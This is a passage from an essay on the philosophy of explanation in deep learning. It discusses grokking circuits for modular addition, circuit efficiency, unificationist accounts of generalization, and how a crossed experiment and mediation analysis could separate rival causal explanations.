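Nanda and colleagues then used the circuit to track the network during training. They measured the *restricted* loss, which is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and the *excluded* loss, which is the training loss without those frequencies. A network that has memorized its training pairs should have a low excluded loss, because memorization doesn't depend on the circles.

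The network memorized for the first 1,400 passes. Its excluded loss fell along with its training loss, and its restricted loss stayed high. From then until pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was already forming. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers faded. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from those answers had been drowning out the general method.

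### What the circuit explains

The circuit explains why this network gets the right answer for pairs outside its training set, because the trigonometric identities it uses hold for every *a* and *b*. This is a much stronger result than a generalization bound. The formula accounts for only 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, but the loss fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, so the other 5% wasn't needed for the right answers.

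Even here, the data are also part of the explanation, because the same circuit would have given mostly wrong answers if the labels had come from multiplication or coin tosses.

The circuit doesn't explain why training built it. A lookup table of about 3,800 entries would have fitted the training pairs just as well, and for thousands of passes the network behaved as if it had one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to argue that interpretability can reveal how networks learn as well as how they compute. Here it does reveal the order of events, but that order doesn't show what caused the change, just as the timing of flatness during grokking couldn't show whether flatness mattered.

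Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay caused grokking, because the sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and dropped sharply as the memorized answers faded. They varied weight decay and found that grokking took much longer with less of it and didn't happen without weight decay or some other regularizer. This was an intervention on training, but it doesn't explain why shrinking the weights should favor the circuit over the memorized answers.

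### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an answer. Once a network fits its training data, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is *efficient* if it gives confident answers with small weights, so training should strengthen the more efficient circuit at the expense of the less efficient one. The comparison is between circuits with equally large outputs, so multiplying all the weights by a constant can't make a circuit look more efficient.

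A lookup table needs more weight for every new example, but a circuit that adds correctly doesn't. Suppose the adding circuit needs weights whose squares total 300, and the table needs 0.25 per example. With 1,000 examples the table's total is 250, which is less than the circuit's, but with 3,831 examples it is about 958. The totals are equal at 1,200 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

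They made four predictions from this theory and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Memorizing should get more expensive as the dataset grows, while the general method should not. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels. These needed larger weights for the same confidence as the dataset grew, but networks that used the general method didn't. Both costs varied a lot with the random seed.
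- **Ungrokking.** If a network that has learned the general method keeps training on a small enough part of the same data, it should go back to memorizing. Test accuracy did fall from very high to near zero, with a sharp transition as the subset got smaller.
- **Strength of weight decay.** The final accuracy after ungrokking should be the same for any amount of weight decay, as long as there is some. The curves for different amounts almost coincided.
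- **Partial grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that ended at 83%.

Ungrokking is the most informative result because the difficulty of finding the general method can't explain it. The network already had that method, which fitted the smaller dataset perfectly, and training still replaced it. By contrast, a network trained from scratch on a small dataset may memorize the data because training can't find the general method. Partial grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory allows it without requiring it.

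The experiments changed the amount of data and the weight decay but did not set efficiency directly. Varma and colleagues did that in a simulation, where two fixed tables of answers stood in for the circuits. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When they let both tables develop at the same speed, test loss fell immediately, without the delay typical of grokking. The simulation shows that the proposed causes are sufficient in principle, but nobody has changed efficiency on its own in a real network, so there it remains only a plausible mediator.

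The theory also relies on weight decay, although other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect in those cases. They don't explain why the general circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one.

### Why circles?

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that a preference for small weights leads to sines and cosines in a simpler network, which has one hidden layer and squares each unit's total input. They define the margin as the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer on any example, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. For addition modulo *p*, if the network has at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units, each hidden unit uses only one frequency in every solution with the largest possible margin.

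A unit adds more to the average margin when its weights are concentrated on one frequency. Each unit has three sets of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Its contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the three sets' strengths at that frequency. Suppose the squared strengths must add up to 3. If all the weight is on one frequency, each strength can be 1, and the product is 1. If it is split evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.707, and the two products add up to 0.707.

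The theorem explains why this network would use waves rather than one of the other solutions that fit equally well. But it assumes training on *every* pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. It also implies that the network uses all the available frequencies, 56 for addition modulo 113, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The two networks differ in architecture and in the norm used for weight decay, so the theorem is at best an approximate guide to the transformer.

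The theorem also does not show that training reaches the largest margin. In experiments by Morwani and colleagues, networks trained by gradient descent came close to it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes how training proceeds in a similar network and finds that the frequencies appear one at a time, with a pause before each.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same task in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. Transformers with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which the paper calls the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it couldn't respond to the input, the network still put the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead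 of adding their angles.

The average works because pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both come to 4 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies toward 8, directly opposite. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because the lines cut the circle into slices. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the center, whatever their sum. Networks make up for this by using several circles. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

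Both methods use circles, so finding circles in a network doesn't show which method it uses. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as it does in the pizza method but not in the clock method. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

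The same caution applies to more general kinds of combination, such as applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. According to Morwani and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that networks learn such tasks by turning each element into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for some of these tasks, the largest-margin solutions have weights built from entries of those matrices. This supports the claim that the networks represent the elements as matrices, but it doesn't show how they combine them. Another method could use the same matrix entries, much as the clock and the pizza use the same circles.

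Many networks used neither method in its familiar form. When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention in their transformers, only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% validation accuracy had nearly perfect circles, as did 6% of the four-layer ones. The clock therefore explains generalization on this task in only some networks.

A more abstract description may cover more of these circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number below 15, because each remainder rules out most candidates and only one number fits both. In a pizza network, one group of units responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer in a similar way, and other groups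 narrow it further. The two methods are the same at this level, and the shared algorithm is a better candidate for explaining why both generalize.

### Circuits in language models

*Alternating Gradient Flows* cites two reports of similar wave-like features in much larger networks, namely pretrained language models that do arithmetic. But arithmetic is unusually favorable, because a proof can show that a method is right for every input. No mathematical identity guarantees that a method for continuing the training text will also work on new text.

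Induction heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They help with new text only because text repeats itself, so the circuit explains this success only in combination with that fact about the data.

It is also harder to say why training produces such circuits. In modular addition, a network can learn two clearly separate circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Varma and colleagues expect language models to have many circuits, for spelling, grammar and so on, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Efficiency is also harder to define in language models, because no single circuit fits the training data perfectly. Other researchers found that networks that had learned to use information in the prompt through induction heads later came to rely on information stored in their weights, unless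 they were trained with weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency could explain this result, but nobody had tested that explanation when they proposed it.

By 2026, researchers had found many readable mechanisms in large models. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes this research as still largely qualitative and more concerned with what networks have learned than with why they learned it. It calls for a theory of training to fill that gap, and compares the relationship between such a theory and interpretability research to that between physics and biology.

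### Readable parts and reasons for success

Batterman and Woodward doubt that making networks readable would automatically explain why they generalize. Networks may succeed by exploiting statistical patterns that are too complicated to translate into concepts people recognize. Batterman and Woodward add that networks will remain obscure to anyone who looks only "under the hood" and ignores the structure of the data.

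Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take nearly the opposite view. They hold that explaining a network is the same as explaining how, and in which ways, it generalizes. A network generalizes by picking up regularities in its training data, and its internal structure forms in the process, so studying that structure should reveal which regularities the network uses. They also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, which is the standard that distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm.

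This is a good reply for the finished network. In modular addition, the circles inside the network reflect the periodic structure of the task. But the reply doesn't explain why training favors one circuit over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves class circuit efficiency as a different kind of explanation, because it relies on a hypothesized quantity instead of describing the network's actual parts. On Woodward's account, it could still be causal if changing efficiency would change which circuit training favors.

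Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that their program depends on an unproven assumption that networks rely on few concepts people can't understand. If the assumption is false, much of what happens inside large models may stay impossible to interpret. Researchers could still change the statistics of the data and measure the effect on the error, because that doesn't require interpreting the network.

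## Unification as a standard for comparing theories

The circuits for modular addition explain how some small networks succeed at one task, but they don't help explain why a ResNet can classify photographs. On the unificationist account, a good explanation covers many such cases at once. Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, tries to revive this account against what he describes as a consensus that the causal account has won. The unificationist account is still worth applying to networks because several well-known theories are meant to explain many puzzling results with one idea.

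### Fewer facts and fewer patterns

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as basic. Physicists once had separate laws for how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and how fast a gas escapes through a small hole. The kinetic theory derives both from the motion of molecules.

Counting facts is difficult because we can join any two with "and". We can deduce either half of "networks can fit random labels, and test error falls as training sets grow" from the whole sentence, but the whole sentence explains neither. Friedman therefore counted only facts that are independently acceptable, meaning that someone could have enough evidence to accept one without enough to accept the other, so the joined sentence still contains two facts. Philip Kitcher objected that Friedman's exact definition also excluded good explanations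 that combine several independent laws.

Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus rules for filling them in. In Newton's mechanics, we add up the forces on an object, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, and calculate its path. The same pattern works for planets, pendulums and cannonballs. For Kitcher, the best theories let us derive many conclusions from a few strict patterns.

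Strictness matters because a loose pattern can yield any conclusion. One of Kitcher's examples is roughly "God wants it to be true that ___, and whatever God wants is true, so ___", where any sentence can fill both blanks. A similar argument about networks would be "This network's bias suits these data, and networks generalize when their bias suits the data, so this network generalizes." If we can only tell whether the bias suits the data by looking at the test error, the argument or its negation will fit any result.

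Unification also has trouble distinguishing causes from effects. Kitcher replied to the flagpole example that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they came to be that size, and that this works whether or not they cast shadows. Deriving heights from shadows would therefore add a pattern without adding conclusions.

The reply fails when the same pattern works in both directions. In the two-weight linear model, gradient descent moved the weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 1.5), and each step halved the error. We can also derive (0.5, 1) from (0.75, 1.5) by running the same equation backward, doubling the error from −1.25 to −2.5 and undoing the step. The two derivations are equally strict, but the later weights don't explain the earlier ones.

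### A soft preference for simplicity

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that much of the generalization puzzle is not specific to deep networks. The unifying idea is a *soft inductive bias*, which favors some functions without excluding others.

One example is a polynomial with a penalty of γ*ʲ* times the squared coefficient of *xʲ*. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on *x* but 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. The model therefore relies mostly on low powers when they fit the data, and uses high powers when they don't. Wilson shows that a 150th-order polynomial of this kind gives reasonable fits to structured data but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some wrong labels. Its predictions get steadily worse as the number of wrong labels rises.

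Wilson applies the same idea to double descent. As a model grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak around the point where the model can just fit the training data, and then fall again. Researchers had described this pattern by 1989, long before it became a puzzle about deep learning.

A linear model is enough to produce the peak. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the labels contain noise with a variance of 1. We use the weights that fit best, or the smallest such weights if there are many. Standard formulas then give the average squared error that the label noise adds on new examples:

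| Number of inputs, and so of weights | Error added by label noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With close to 100 inputs, there are few ways to fit the noise, and fitting it takes large weights. With 1,000 inputs, many tiny weights can fit the noise together, and they hardly affect predictions on new examples.

Wilson explains the second fall partly by the small norm and by *effective dimensionality*, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data firmly fix the weights. It is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian, where α is a constant. Effective dimensionality falls as models grow past the peak in the experiments Wilson presents, but in the example above, with α = 1, it rises from about 90 at 100 inputs to almost 100 at 1,000. Only the norm explains the second fall there, so effective dimensionality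 fails to unify even linear models.

The formal part of the framework consists of PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. Wilson points out that such a bound holds for any prior, even one unrelated to how the network was trained. This makes the theorem very general but not strict, because a badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. A stricter version measures complexity by the size of the compressed file that stores the trained network, which anyone can measure without test data. It leads to the claim that larger networks compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. This could easily have been false, but Wilson reports that it is true.

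The framework's breadth also limits what it can explain. If polynomials and Gaussian processes share a soft preference for simplicity with networks, that preference can't be the whole reason networks beat them on photographs. Wilson accepts this and attributes much of the difference to representation learning, in which networks learn which inputs to treat as similar instead of relying on a fixed measure of similarity.

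### Agreement between examples

Chatterjee and Zielinski look for a common pattern in the training step. Each example has its own gradient, and gradient descent follows the average. Where many gradients agree, they add up to a large change that doesn't depend on any single example, so it should also help with new ones. Where they don't agree, training has to fit each example separately. The measure of agreement, which they call coherence, is

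α = (squared length of the average gradient) / (average squared length of the individual gradients)

In the toy dataset with a shared feature, the average gradient is proportional to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), with a squared length of 1.25. Each individual gradient has a squared length of 2 on the same scale, so α is 1.25/2, or 0.625. Multiplying α by the number of examples, four, gives 2.5, so a step for one example helps 2.5 examples on average, including itself. Without the shared feature, the result is 1.

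For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coherence peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 images. When random noise replaced the images, it usually stayed below 5, but for AlexNet it still reached 40. Chatterjee and Zielinski explain the AlexNet result by looking at each layer separately. Coherence in the first layer stayed near 1 on noise, so that layer was probably doing the memorizing. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less strict. Unless the theory specifies in advance which layer matters, its defenders can respond to high coherence on random data by looking for a layer where coherence is low.

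Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem doesn't explain the difference between real and random data either. Its bound on the generalization gap contains the factor √(2(1 − α)). A value of 40 in 50,000 gives an α of 0.0008, and a value of 5 gives 0.0001, so the factor differs by only 0.035% between the two. They acknowledge that the bound is extremely loose and that α has a strong effect only when it is close to 1.

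They have better evidence from an intervention. For each weight, they computed the gradient on three small batches and used the median instead of the average, which reduces the influence of changes that only one batch supports. They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which half the training images were noise. With averaging, the network learned both the real images and the noise, and its generalization gap was 77.13 points. With the median, it learned only the real images, and the gap was 25.90 points.

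This is good evidence that weakly supported changes are responsible for memorization, but much weaker evidence about what produces good predictions. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank almost entirely because the network stopped fitting the noise. With averaging, training accuracy was about 100%, so test accuracy must have been about 23%. With the median, training accuracy was below 50%, so test accuracy was at most about 24%.

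Chatterjee and Zielinski also list seven criteria for a satisfactory theory. It should explain memorization and generalization together, account for the effects of width and depth, apply to unmodified networks, and imply that more data helps. It should also treat early stopping like full training, work with or without random batches, and not depend on details such as the activation function. These criteria favor broad theories, as Kitcher's account does, but none of them rules out a theory that could have fitted the opposite results just as easily. Chatterjee and Zielinski considered requiring the same explanation for models with fewer weights than examples, but left this out because double descent would make it hard to satisfy.

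### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a research program called *learning mechanics*, by analogy with mechanics in physics. It combines five kinds of work:

- **Solvable models**, such as deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
- **Limits**, such as infinitely wide networks. Depending on how the output is scaled, their internal features either stay almost fixed or change to suit the data.
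- **Empirical laws**, such as the power laws by which test loss falls as data, network size and computation increase.
- **Theories of hyperparameters**, including a rule for adjusting training to width. With this rule, researchers can choose a learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one.
- **Universal behavior**. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

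According to the paper, a theory should also make quantitative predictions that experiments can check and have clear limits on where it applies. Some of the work meets this standard, such as the prediction that training on the full dataset drives sharpness up to its stability limit. But this prediction is about training, and the paper lists as open problems how curvature affects generalization and whether deep learning minimizes some measure of complexity.

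Critics object that researchers in this area have mostly re-derived patterns that others had already found by experiment. The main practical success is a set of rules for scaling hyperparameters, which engineers might have found by trial and error or with simpler arguments. Critics also find the title too ambitious, because learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned. In response to doubts about usefulness, the paper argues that theories of small parts of deep learning can help before anyone has a theory of large language models.

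A unificationist would raise Friedman's problem, which is that joining two laws with "and" doesn't unify them. Grouping five kinds of research under one name may not unify them either. The paper concedes that solvable models of nonlinear learning don't yet share a framework. Its best candidate for a unifying claim is the *discretization hypothesis*, which treats finite networks as rough approximations to infinite ones. The hypothesis would be false if being finite had a general benefit that networks couldn't get in any other way, so it rules out some possible results.

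### Comparing what they cover

In the table below, "derived" means that the theory's assumptions imply the result, at least in a simplified model. "Accommodated" means that the theory can describe the result but doesn't imply it.

| Phenomenon | Soft inductive biases | Gradient agreement | Learning mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting random labels | Derived for polynomials with enough terms | Derived in the toy model, where training fits each example separately | Derived for infinitely wide networks |
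| Double descent | Derived in linear models; accommodated in networks by measuring effective dimensionality | Silent, because the theory leaves out models with few weights | Derived in linear models |
| Grokking | Silent, because Wilson sets it aside | Accommodated only with help from weight decay or large steps | Accommodated by separate models of different tasks |
| Fall in error with more data | Accommodated, because the bounds are consistent with scaling laws | Accommodated, because the bound shrinks but doesn't give the rate | Accommodated, because nobody can reliably predict the exponents |
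| Failure on unsuitable data | Accommodated, because a loose bound doesn't imply failure | Derived in the toy model without a shared feature | Derived for networks with fixed features, whose error depends on how well the features match the task |

Grokking is the hardest case for gradient agreement. Chatterjee and Zielinski predict that if the learning rate is small enough, the generalization gap can't shrink as training continues, but in grokking it shrinks dramatically. They say weight decay removes weakly supported changes, which might explain the exception, though researchers have also observed grokking without weight decay.

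All the results marked "derived" come from models that are linear in their weights, including infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed. Similar mathematics covers polynomials, linear regression and some very wide networks, which is real unification. But networks with fixed features often need far more data than ordinary ones, as in the artificial hierarchy of Cagnetta and colleagues. The theories are therefore most unified where they leave out feature learning, which may account for much of the success of deep networks.

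A pluralist could reply that these phenomena don't need a common explanation, because each involves a different contrast. Work on fitting random labels compares networks trained on true and random labels, double descent compares models of different sizes, and grokking compares two points in the same training run. On this view, a theory that explains one of these contrasts shouldn't lose credit for not explaining the others.

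But pluralism doesn't remove disagreements about the same contrast. Wilson thinks the optimizer's bias probably plays no major role in generalization, while Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute generalization to the way gradient descent averages gradients. The evidence creates problems for both views. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, random sampling used no gradients and still did much better than guessing, so gradient agreement isn't necessary to do better than guessing. Wilson relies on guess-and-check experiments by Chiang and colleagues, but Peleg and Hein later found that gradient descent had been badly configured in those experiments.

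### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

Batterman and Rice (2014) describe a different kind of unity in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a very simple model can explain the behavior of complicated systems even if the features it shares with them aren't what makes it explanatory. The explanation is an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant.

Adding up random numbers is a simple example. The totals of 1,000 coin tosses and of 1,000 dice rolls follow nearly the same bell curve, once we adjust for their averages and spreads. We explain this by proving that when we add many independent numbers, almost nothing about them except their averages and spreads affects the distribution of the total. The proof doesn't rely on any physical feature that coins and dice share.

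*Modeling Multiscale Patterns* uses the term *universality class* for a set of systems that behave alike despite their physical differences. Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) takes critical phenomena as the paradigm case. Near certain temperatures, for example, some fluids and magnets follow the same mathematical laws. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly zooming out to show which details stop mattering.

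Researchers have found behavior that different networks share, but they mostly haven't explained why the networks share it. The nearly identical pictures from different image generators show that some details of architecture make little difference to image generation. A minimal-model explanation would also have to show why those details make little difference, which the discretization hypothesis might do for width. Any such explanation would need limits, because architecture clearly mattered on CIFAR-10, where the small Inception network did far better than the perceptrons.

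Batterman and Rice regard renormalization explanations as noncausal, but *Universality caused* (2019) argues that the usual reasons for this view don't hold up. For networks, a detail is irrelevant in the interventionist sense if changing it within some range, while keeping the data and other relevant settings the same, would not change the result. Showing that a detail is irrelevant can rule it out as a cause, but it doesn't identify the cause that makes networks generalize.

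### Whether unification is evidence of a cause

A theory gains support when it correctly predicts several results that could have turned out differently. If four independent results each had a 50% chance of occurring, the chance of getting all four right by luck is 1 in 16. If the first result guarantees the other three, that chance is 1 in 2. Results the theory was adjusted to fit add much less support, because it might have been adjusted to fit other results just as well. So Sterkenburg and colleagues are right not to count the word "simplicity" as a unifying explanation when nothing connects it to generalization.

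Even a strict, successful pattern may identify the wrong variable as the cause. Barometer readings could unify facts about wind, clouds and rain almost as well as air pressure does, though the readings don't cause any of these.

Unification is still useful for deciding which interventions to try. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the average gradient with a median because their theory implied that weakly supported changes cause memorization. The causal evidence came from the result of that replacement, and it would have been just as strong if the theory had covered nothing else.

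## How an experiment could separate the rival explanations

Most interventions so far have tested one claim at a time, in different networks and on different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. A single experiment could vary the search method, the prior and the data together. The one described here is an illustration that nobody has run.

### Three factors at once

Suppose a researcher trains small networks to sort inputs into two equally common classes, so guessing gives an error of 50%. The researcher varies three things:

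- **Search.** Either gradient descent finds the weights, or the researcher draws random weights until some fit the training data.
- **Prior.** Random weights favor simple functions either strongly or weakly. In networks with tanh units, larger weights weaken the preference.
- **Data.** Both datasets have the same inputs. In the smooth one, similar inputs usually have the same label, and in the rough one they often have different labels. The same share of labels is wrong in both, so the lowest possible error is the same.

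This gives eight combinations. The first three claims in the table are extreme because, under each, one factor alone determines the error. The fourth is that low error requires both smooth data and a preference for smooth functions, which can come from either gradient descent or a strong prior.

| Search | Prior | Data | Implicit bias alone | Simplicity prior alone | Data structure alone | Learner suits data | Do the predictions differ? |
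|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Strong | Smooth | Low | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Gradient descent | Weak | Smooth | Low | High | Low | Low | **Yes** |
| Random sampling | Strong | Smooth | High | Low | Low | Low | **Yes** |
| Random sampling | Weak | Smooth | High | High | Low | High | **Yes** |
| Gradient descent | Strong | Rough | Low | Low | High | High | **Yes** |
| Gradient descent | Weak | Rough | Low | High | High | High | **Yes** |
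| Random sampling | Strong | Rough | High | Low | High | High | **Yes** |
| Random sampling | Weak | Rough | High | High | High | High | No |

Ordinary image classification belongs in the first row, where all four claims predict the same result. Networks' success there is therefore not evidence for one claim over another, however often they succeed.

Real results would not divide as neatly into "low" and "high". Suppose that on smooth data, gradient descent has an error of 10% with the strong prior and 20% with the weak one, while random sampling has 18% and 45%. Compared with random sampling, gradient descent lowers the error by 8 points with the strong prior and by 25 with the weak one. A researcher who tested only the strong prior would underestimate how much the optimizer can reduce error, because that prior already removes much of the error that gradient descent removes under the weak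 one.

Crossing the factors also helps with a weakness of earlier experiments on the prior, in which larger random weights also changed where gradient descent started. Random sampling has no starting point, so if the weak prior also raises error under random sampling, the starting point can't fully explain the increase.

Flatness has no column because the researcher measures it instead of setting it. If gradient descent finds flatter minima than random sampling, the flatness claim makes the same predictions as the implicit-bias claim. If the strong prior leads to flatter minima, it makes the same predictions as the simplicity-prior claim. To separate these claims, the researcher also needs to randomly assign runs within each combination to a push toward flatter minima, a push toward sharper ones, or no push, and measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't change. After random sampling,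 the push would have to move the weights while keeping every training answer correct.

The flatness claim predicts that pushing a network toward flatter minima will lower its error on smooth data, whatever the search method. The push may have little effect after gradient descent, though. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatter minima doesn't improve generalization much, and they take this as support for the view that stochastic gradient descent already favors flat minima. If it does, the push may have a larger effect after random sampling.

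### Published experiments that come close

The closest published design is by Pakman and colleagues, who crossed three ways of finding weights (random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and small-batch gradient descent) with three training set sizes, three architectures and two datasets. But they didn't vary the prior separately from the architecture, and they didn't measure flatness. Their two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, also differ in many ways besides smoothness.

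Other experiments have tested other parts of this design. Mingard and colleagues varied the prior and the complexity of the target together, but trained their networks only by gradient descent. Han and colleagues pushed networks toward sharp minima without varying the prior or the smoothness of the data.

A few researchers have intervened partway through training. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports experiments that changed one setting in the middle of a run, for instance by cutting the batch size to 8. Until the change, sharpness followed the same path as in an unchanged run. It then quickly moved to the path of a run with the new setting, sometimes after a sudden jump in the loss. This is good evidence that the setting controls sharpness, because the two runs were alike until the change. But the plots show sharpness and training loss,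 not test error, so they bear only on the first link of the flatness claim, from training settings to sharpness.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) intervened on a different property, spectral entropy, in small transformers that show grokking. Spectral entropy is high when a network's internal representations vary about equally in many directions and low when they vary mostly in a few. It normally falls before the network generalizes. To keep it high, the researchers replaced 10% of each example's representation with that of another example at every training step. In a third group, they also rescaled the weights so that the weight norm followed its usual course.

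| Condition | Runs that generalized | Average number of steps before they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed representations | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed representations, norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The third group is a control that shows the delay doesn't depend on a change in the norm. But mixing also changes the training loss, since the network must classify blurred examples, and this could slow learning whatever happens to the entropy. Truong and colleagues don't claim full causal proof, and they found that entropy also fell in multilayer perceptrons that never generalized.

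### How much works through flatness

Even if flatness matters, a training setting may affect the error in other ways. Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a mediator, such as flatness, and the part that doesn't. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined such effects in 1992, and Pearl developed the definitions further in 2001.

Here is an invented example for batch size, flatness and test error:

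| Batch size | Runs that end at a flat minimum | Error if flat | Error if sharp | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 10% | 14% | 10.8% |
| Large | 30% | 11% | 19% | 16.6% |

The *total effect* of switching to large batches is 16.6 − 10.8 = 5.8 points. If we switched to large batches but kept the share of flat minima at 80%, the error would be 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 19 = 12.6%, so the *direct effect* is 1.8 points. If we kept small batches but lowered the share of flat minima to 30%, the error would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 14 = 12.8%, so the *indirect effect* is 2.0 points.

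These add up to only 3.8 points. The other 2.0 points appear only when both batch size and flatness change, because a sharp minimum worsens generalization by 8 points with large batches and 4 with small ones. Flatness therefore accounts for 2.0 or 4.0 of the 5.8 points, depending on which batch size we hold fixed.

The calculation gives causal effects only if nothing confounds batch size with flatness or error, and nothing confounds flatness with error. Assigning batch sizes at random ensures the first condition but not the second. Suppose every flat network in the example also computes a simpler function, and only simplicity affects the error. The table would look exactly the same, but flatness would have no effect. The standard formulas for direct and indirect effects would fail even if the researcher measured simplicity, because batch size would affect this confounder.

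Analysts usually control for a common cause by comparing cases in which it is the same. But networks with the same weights and training data also have the same flatness, so comparing them can't show whether flatness affects the error. Researchers can only match networks on a few summaries of the weights, such as the norm, and assume that nothing else about the weights matters. Randomly assigning networks to be pushed toward flat or sharp minima avoids that assumption, but only if the push affects the error solely through flatness.

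Real data rarely allow even the calculation in a mediation analysis. Johannsen found that test accuracy fell from 85.52% at a batch size of 32 to 83.27% at 2,048, with a perfect fit to the training data in both cases. This 2.25-point difference is the total effect of changing the batch size and the learning rate together. A mediation analysis would need both flat and sharp networks at each batch size, but the curvature measurements come from only two networks, one for each of two batch sizes.

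### Which runs count

Studies of generalization often keep only the runs that fit the training data. This selection can create a false association or hide a real one, because both the search method and the data affect which runs fit.

Suppose a researcher tries each method on 100 easy training sets and 100 hard ones without recording which are which. Random sampling gets a fixed number of draws per training set, and the run fails if no draw fits the set. Any network that fits has a test error of 20% on an easy set and 40% on a hard one, whichever method found it.

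| Method | Easy sets fitted | Hard sets fitted | Average error of the runs kept | The same, if gradient descent really lowered the error by 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100 | 100 | 30% | 22% |
| Random sampling | 90 | 10 | 22% | 22% |

In the fourth column, random sampling seems 8 points better, although the method makes no difference. In the last column, gradient descent is 8 points better on every training set, but the two methods look equal.

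This problem does arise in comparisons of this kind. Peleg and Hein report that gradient descent fitted their small training sets from almost every starting point. Random networks fit far less often, sometimes less often than labels chosen by coin toss would, because many of them give every input the same answer. Peleg and Hein guard against the bias by giving both methods the same images and drawing random networks until enough of them fit. The illustrative experiment should do the same.

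Large correlational studies also select their runs. Jiang and colleagues discarded networks that didn't reach the target training loss, but these were fewer than 5% of the total, which limits the selection bias. Cheng and colleagues likewise kept only networks with a small training loss.

Selection probably made the effect in the grokking experiment look smaller. Truong and colleagues calculated the norm-matched group's average from the 28 runs that generalized, leaving out two that hadn't after 50,000 steps. Counting those two as 50,000 each would raise the average from 22,664 to about 24,500 steps, and the true figure would be higher.

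### Seeds, training loss and advance predictions

Random seeds work partly like random assignment in a drug trial, since they keep a lucky set of starting weights from favoring one condition. They also have an advantage over patients, because the same seed can receive every treatment. For instance, a researcher can compare a strong and a weak prior by using the same random numbers for both and multiplying them by a larger constant for the weak one. But seeds don't randomize flatness, which depends on everything that happens during training.

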